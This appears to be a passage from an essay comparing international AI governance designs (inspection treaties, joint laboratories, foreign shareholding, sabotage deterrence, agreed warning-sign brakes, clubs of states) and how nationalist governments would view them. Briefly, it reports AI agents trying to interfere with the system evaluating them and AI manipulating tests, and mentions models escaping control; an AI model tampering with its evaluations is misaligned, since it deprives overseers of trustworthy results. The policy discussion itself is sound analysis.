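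This arrangement could let a nationalist government keep foreign inspectors out of its laboratories. Each country's institute might run the most sensitive tests on that country's own models, and the other institutes would accept its results. But the American and Chinese governments would have to believe what each other's institutes reported. Both countries would have to take part from the start, and any other country with very large data centres would have to join later.

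A government would also have to let the network order its companies to pause on uncertain evidence. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's test results, and Britain's institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. A politician who wanted to defy the order could easily call it a foreign attempt to hold the nation back.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reject the comparison with the IAEA because nuclear plants are separate from most of a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI is used in both civilian and military systems, and the two uses can look identical, so inspectors might have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using a model. Vaynman and Volpe call this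 a "dead zone" for arms control and think the problem would remain whatever the political conditions. If they are right, replacing nationalist governments with internationalist ones would not make a treaty based on such inspections workable.

Their objection is strongest against rules about what a model may do. A treaty that only capped the size of training runs could rely more on chip counts and power use, but it would regulate less, since a permitted model could still be used to guide weapons.

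### A joint international project

The modern proposals most similar to the Baruch Plan would move the most dangerous work into one shared laboratory. Above a second threshold, Bilge would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models, and Miotti and Wasil would allow only a "Multinational AGI Consortium" to do so.

One model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the council. Another is Intelsat, which built a worldwide satellite network from 1964. Its members had votes largely in proportion to their investment and use of the network, although each country had one vote in a second body. The United States began with about 61% of the voting power, and its share fell over time. France joined under Charles de Gaulle, who had refused to sign the nuclear test ban a year earlier.

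A nationalist government in a leading country would find Intelsat's rules much easier to accept than CERN's, since it could keep control at first. Its partners would have to accept that control, perhaps during the years when the project made its most important decisions. Under either set of rules, a government would have to share its best models and give up the right to decide alone how to use them.

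The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, compares these governance models in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could stop spies from stealing its AI models, a problem that hardly arises in basic physics. Cost is another difficulty, because CERN's budget of under $2 billion a year is a tiny fraction of what large technology companies spend on data centres.

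A project limited to allies could vet its staff more easily, but it would exclude China and give it a strong incentive to compete. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a rival network, Intersputnik. Bostrom therefore thinks a joint project would be the world's only one if all capable states also agreed to stop their own, and he sees little political will for that. Defenders of a joint project can reply that states might close their national projects for a laboratory they partly controlled, even if they would never do so for a foreign company, and Bostrom admits this is possible.

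### Foreign shareholders under a host country's law

Bostrom prefers a model that needs no treaty. Companies would continue to develop AGI under their host country's law, but people, funds and governments anywhere, including in rival countries, could buy shares. He suggests capping any one country's stake at perhaps 20%. Rivals would then profit from a company's success and have some say in its conduct, which might make them less eager to race against it or sabotage it.

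Bostrom's example separates profits from control by using three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. A company might issue 1,000 million one-vote shares, 100 million ten-vote shares and 2 million thousand-vote shares. A foreign state that bought a fifth of the one-vote shares would then receive about 18% of the profits but only 5% of the votes. Founders who held all the thousand-vote shares would have half the votes with less than 0.2% of the shares.

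The host government could still regulate the company or stop it from training more advanced models. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. To make that promise harder to break, the company could place data centres abroad. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys. For example, nine countries could each send a regular signal, and the data centres would run only while at least four signals arrived. Shutting them down would then require at least six countries to withhold their signals.

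Only the host country has to agree, but American nationalists would find the terms hard to accept. They would have to allow Chinese investors into a strategic industry and perhaps let foreigners switch off data centres on American soil. Nationalist governments elsewhere would have to leave safety decisions largely to the US government. Bostrom concedes that shares are not enough today to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

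The arrangement depends above all on the host country keeping its word. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* notes that China restricts foreign investment and that even the United States may be unable to make a believable promise. Bostrom replies that foreigners still buy American bonds, which shows they trust the country to honour its financial commitments. That comparison is weak, because a government might gain far more by seizing the most powerful technology in the world than by defaulting on a bond. Events in 2026 also weaken his argument. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and the company had to disable both. Foreign shareholders would have kept their shares but lost access to the technology.

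Bostrom's better defence is that the realistic alternatives are worse. A nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He estimates that its ownership would be less equal than that of the world's stock markets. On the Gini scale, where 1 means one person owns everything, it would score 0.96, compared with roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for stock markets. Other critics object that his model would enrich the people who created the danger and would not lead to a pause. Bostrom answers that governments could raise taxes on the AI companies, and accepts that a pause would need a different proposal.

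### Restraint without trust

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival countries could restrain each other by threatening sabotage, an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that borrows from nuclear deterrence. If one country came close to dominating the others through AI, the others would sabotage its project, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

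Deterrence seems to be the design most compatible with nationalism because it needs no signed treaty, votes or inspectors. It still requires a nation to leave its own data centres open to attack and to accept sabotage without escalating. A nationalist leader would find it very hard to explain to voters why the United States should not retaliate for a Chinese cyberattack on an American laboratory.

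Karl Mueller, another contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, shows how the threats could fail. A country can't deter covert sabotage by threatening retaliation unless it can identify the attacker. A country that is losing the race may also gladly accept retaliation in kind, because it would lose less than its rival. And the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs to private companies, so the government could not easily make it vulnerable enough to reassure China. Mueller is less pessimistic about deterring open war. Leaders have usually avoided risks they knew to be very large, and he sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in a dispute about AI.

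As an alternative to sabotage, Wagman proposes that Washington and Beijing agree to slow or stop specified kinds of AI development if warning signs chosen in advance show that dangerous abilities are arriving faster than safeguards. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or a sudden jump in computing power. The two governments would not negotiate a general limit on the pace of development or settle their differences over censorship and military AI.

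Only two governments have to agree at first, and neither has to accept the other's values. Each would still have to stop its own companies at what could be the most valuable moment in the race. They would also have to decide how serious a warning sign must be to justify stopping. Wagman mentions that OpenAI's agents had already tried to interfere with the system evaluating them during the Hugging Face incident. Two governments could easily disagree about whether such an event should trigger a halt.

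Many of these signs are visible only inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators in companies, but Wagman points out that the Chinese government would still not know whether another American laboratory was continuing in secret. The reply, as in the Safe or Race game, is that detection only has to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

Suspicion of motives might be as large an obstacle as detection. A column in Jewish World Review describes growing Chinese interest in the safety of advanced AI, with the monthly number of papers on the subject rising by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Its author thinks the harder task is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not a pretext for holding China back.

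### How the designs compare

| Design | Rung | States needed | Loss of sovereignty | Dependence on trust | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | 3, rising to 5 if worldwide | The United States, China and chip suppliers, then nearly all | Moderate: no right to build it, and checks on large computing sites | Low while training needs large sites, higher later | Fragile: one major power's exit could restart the race |
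| Treaty with inspectors | 3 | The United States and China, then others with large data centres | High: auditors can stop national companies | Moderate: each side relies on the other's audits | Somewhat stronger if national laws and institutes are in place |
| Joint project | 4, or 5 if it is the only one | A few, or all capable states for a monopoly | Very high: shared control of the best models | High: partners could steal models | Hard to leave, but a host could seize the site |
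| Open Global Investment | Shares benefits as on 4, without joint control | One host | Moderate for the host, high for countries that rely on it | High: investors rely on the host's promise | Weak, though investors would resist seizure |
| Mutual deterrence | None | Two or more able to sabotage | Little on paper, but data centres stay vulnerable | Low | Needs no renewal, but a reckless leader could start a war |
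| Warning signs and brakes | 3 | The United States and China | Moderate: an agreed duty to slow down | Low if each side can detect cheating | Fragile if the brakes are only a leaders' promise |

The arrangements that require the least consent from other governments also do the least to make AI safe. Shareholders can share the profits of a system that nobody controls, and deterrence may stop a rival from winning without preventing accidents on either side. A ban is an exception because it would prevent the danger without putting national AI under joint control. Its political difficulty comes more from disagreement about the danger than from the powers it would create.

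### The case against a single authority

Both liberals and nationalists opposed a world authority long before AI. Immanuel Kant wanted a federation of free states because he feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". The liberal philosopher John Rawls agreed that a world government would be either despotic or torn by civil conflict. Yoram Hazony, a nationalist writer, defends a world of independent nations partly because each can try its own way of living and learn from the others.

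AI gives people more reason to fear concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to develop superintelligence might be able to automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army and disarm every other military power. If that is right, the directors of a successful international project would have more power than any government. Member states could not force them to follow the project's charter, and citizens would have no other country to flee to.

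Accountability would be difficult even with honest directors. In the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, states with only about 8% of the world's people could in principle form a two-thirds majority. Allocating votes by population would give India and China together more than a third, and allocating them by investment would favour the rich. A liberal would object that many of the people represented have no free elections at home. A nationalist would object even if every member were a perfect democracy, because foreigners could still outvote the nation on matters it considers its own.

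Supporters of an authority can answer that a race might concentrate power even more, in one government or company that isn't accountable to the rest of the world. They can also propose dividing power within the institution by spreading data centres among countries or requiring several keys to run them. These safeguards would help, but they would also make it easier for a few members to block a decision in an emergency.

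How much the objection matters depends on what the authority does. It applies fully to a joint project that alone possesses the most powerful AI. It is weaker against a ban, because nobody would possess such AI, though enforcement could still require wide surveillance of computing. It hardly applies to an agreement between two governments that inspect each other and can each withdraw. Someone who fears world government could therefore consistently support a verified agreement between the United States and China.

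### Clubs of a few states

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive system for a new technology, and that the rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance grew from narrow, practical steps. The US and Chinese governments disagree about the United Nations' role in overseeing AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), so starting with a club would also avoid that dispute.

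The Financial Action Task Force shows how a club of countries can spread its rules. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, with 16 members and no treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards. Trager's team has proposed something similar for AI, in which an international body would certify countries that enforce common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

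Nationalist governments might comply to keep their access to markets, even if they disliked the club. But this pressure works best on countries that need what the members sell. It would work on most states that depend on foreign chips, but much less well on China as it learns to make its own.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. They cite rockets, whose military and civilian uses became easier to tell apart once the superpowers put missiles in underground silos and launched satellites from above-ground pads. Such a cartel could make later arms control easier, but it would do little about a civilian model that escaped control, so it would complement limits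 on transformative AI more than replace them.

A club can also deepen the division between its members and outsiders. According to China-US Focus, the American-led AI framework is widely seen in China as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. In the simplest of Armstrong and colleagues' race models, with µ = 1, three teams with enmity of 0.5 face a 33% risk of disaster. If two of them merge and the two remaining sides become fully hostile, the risk rises to 50%. Starting from five teams, where the risk is 60%, the same division into two hostile camps would lower it to 50%. Whether an allied club makes a race safer therefore depends on how many competitors it removes and how much hostility it adds.

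Which countries join matters more than how many. A club of only America's allies could agree on common tests and perhaps share a laboratory, but it would become a substitute for wider governance if its purpose was to stay ahead of China. An agreement that began with only the United States and China could still cover most of the computing power behind the largest models. Other governments might resent rules they had not written, but they would be more likely to join if the two founders accepted the same limits and offered access to useful AI in return.
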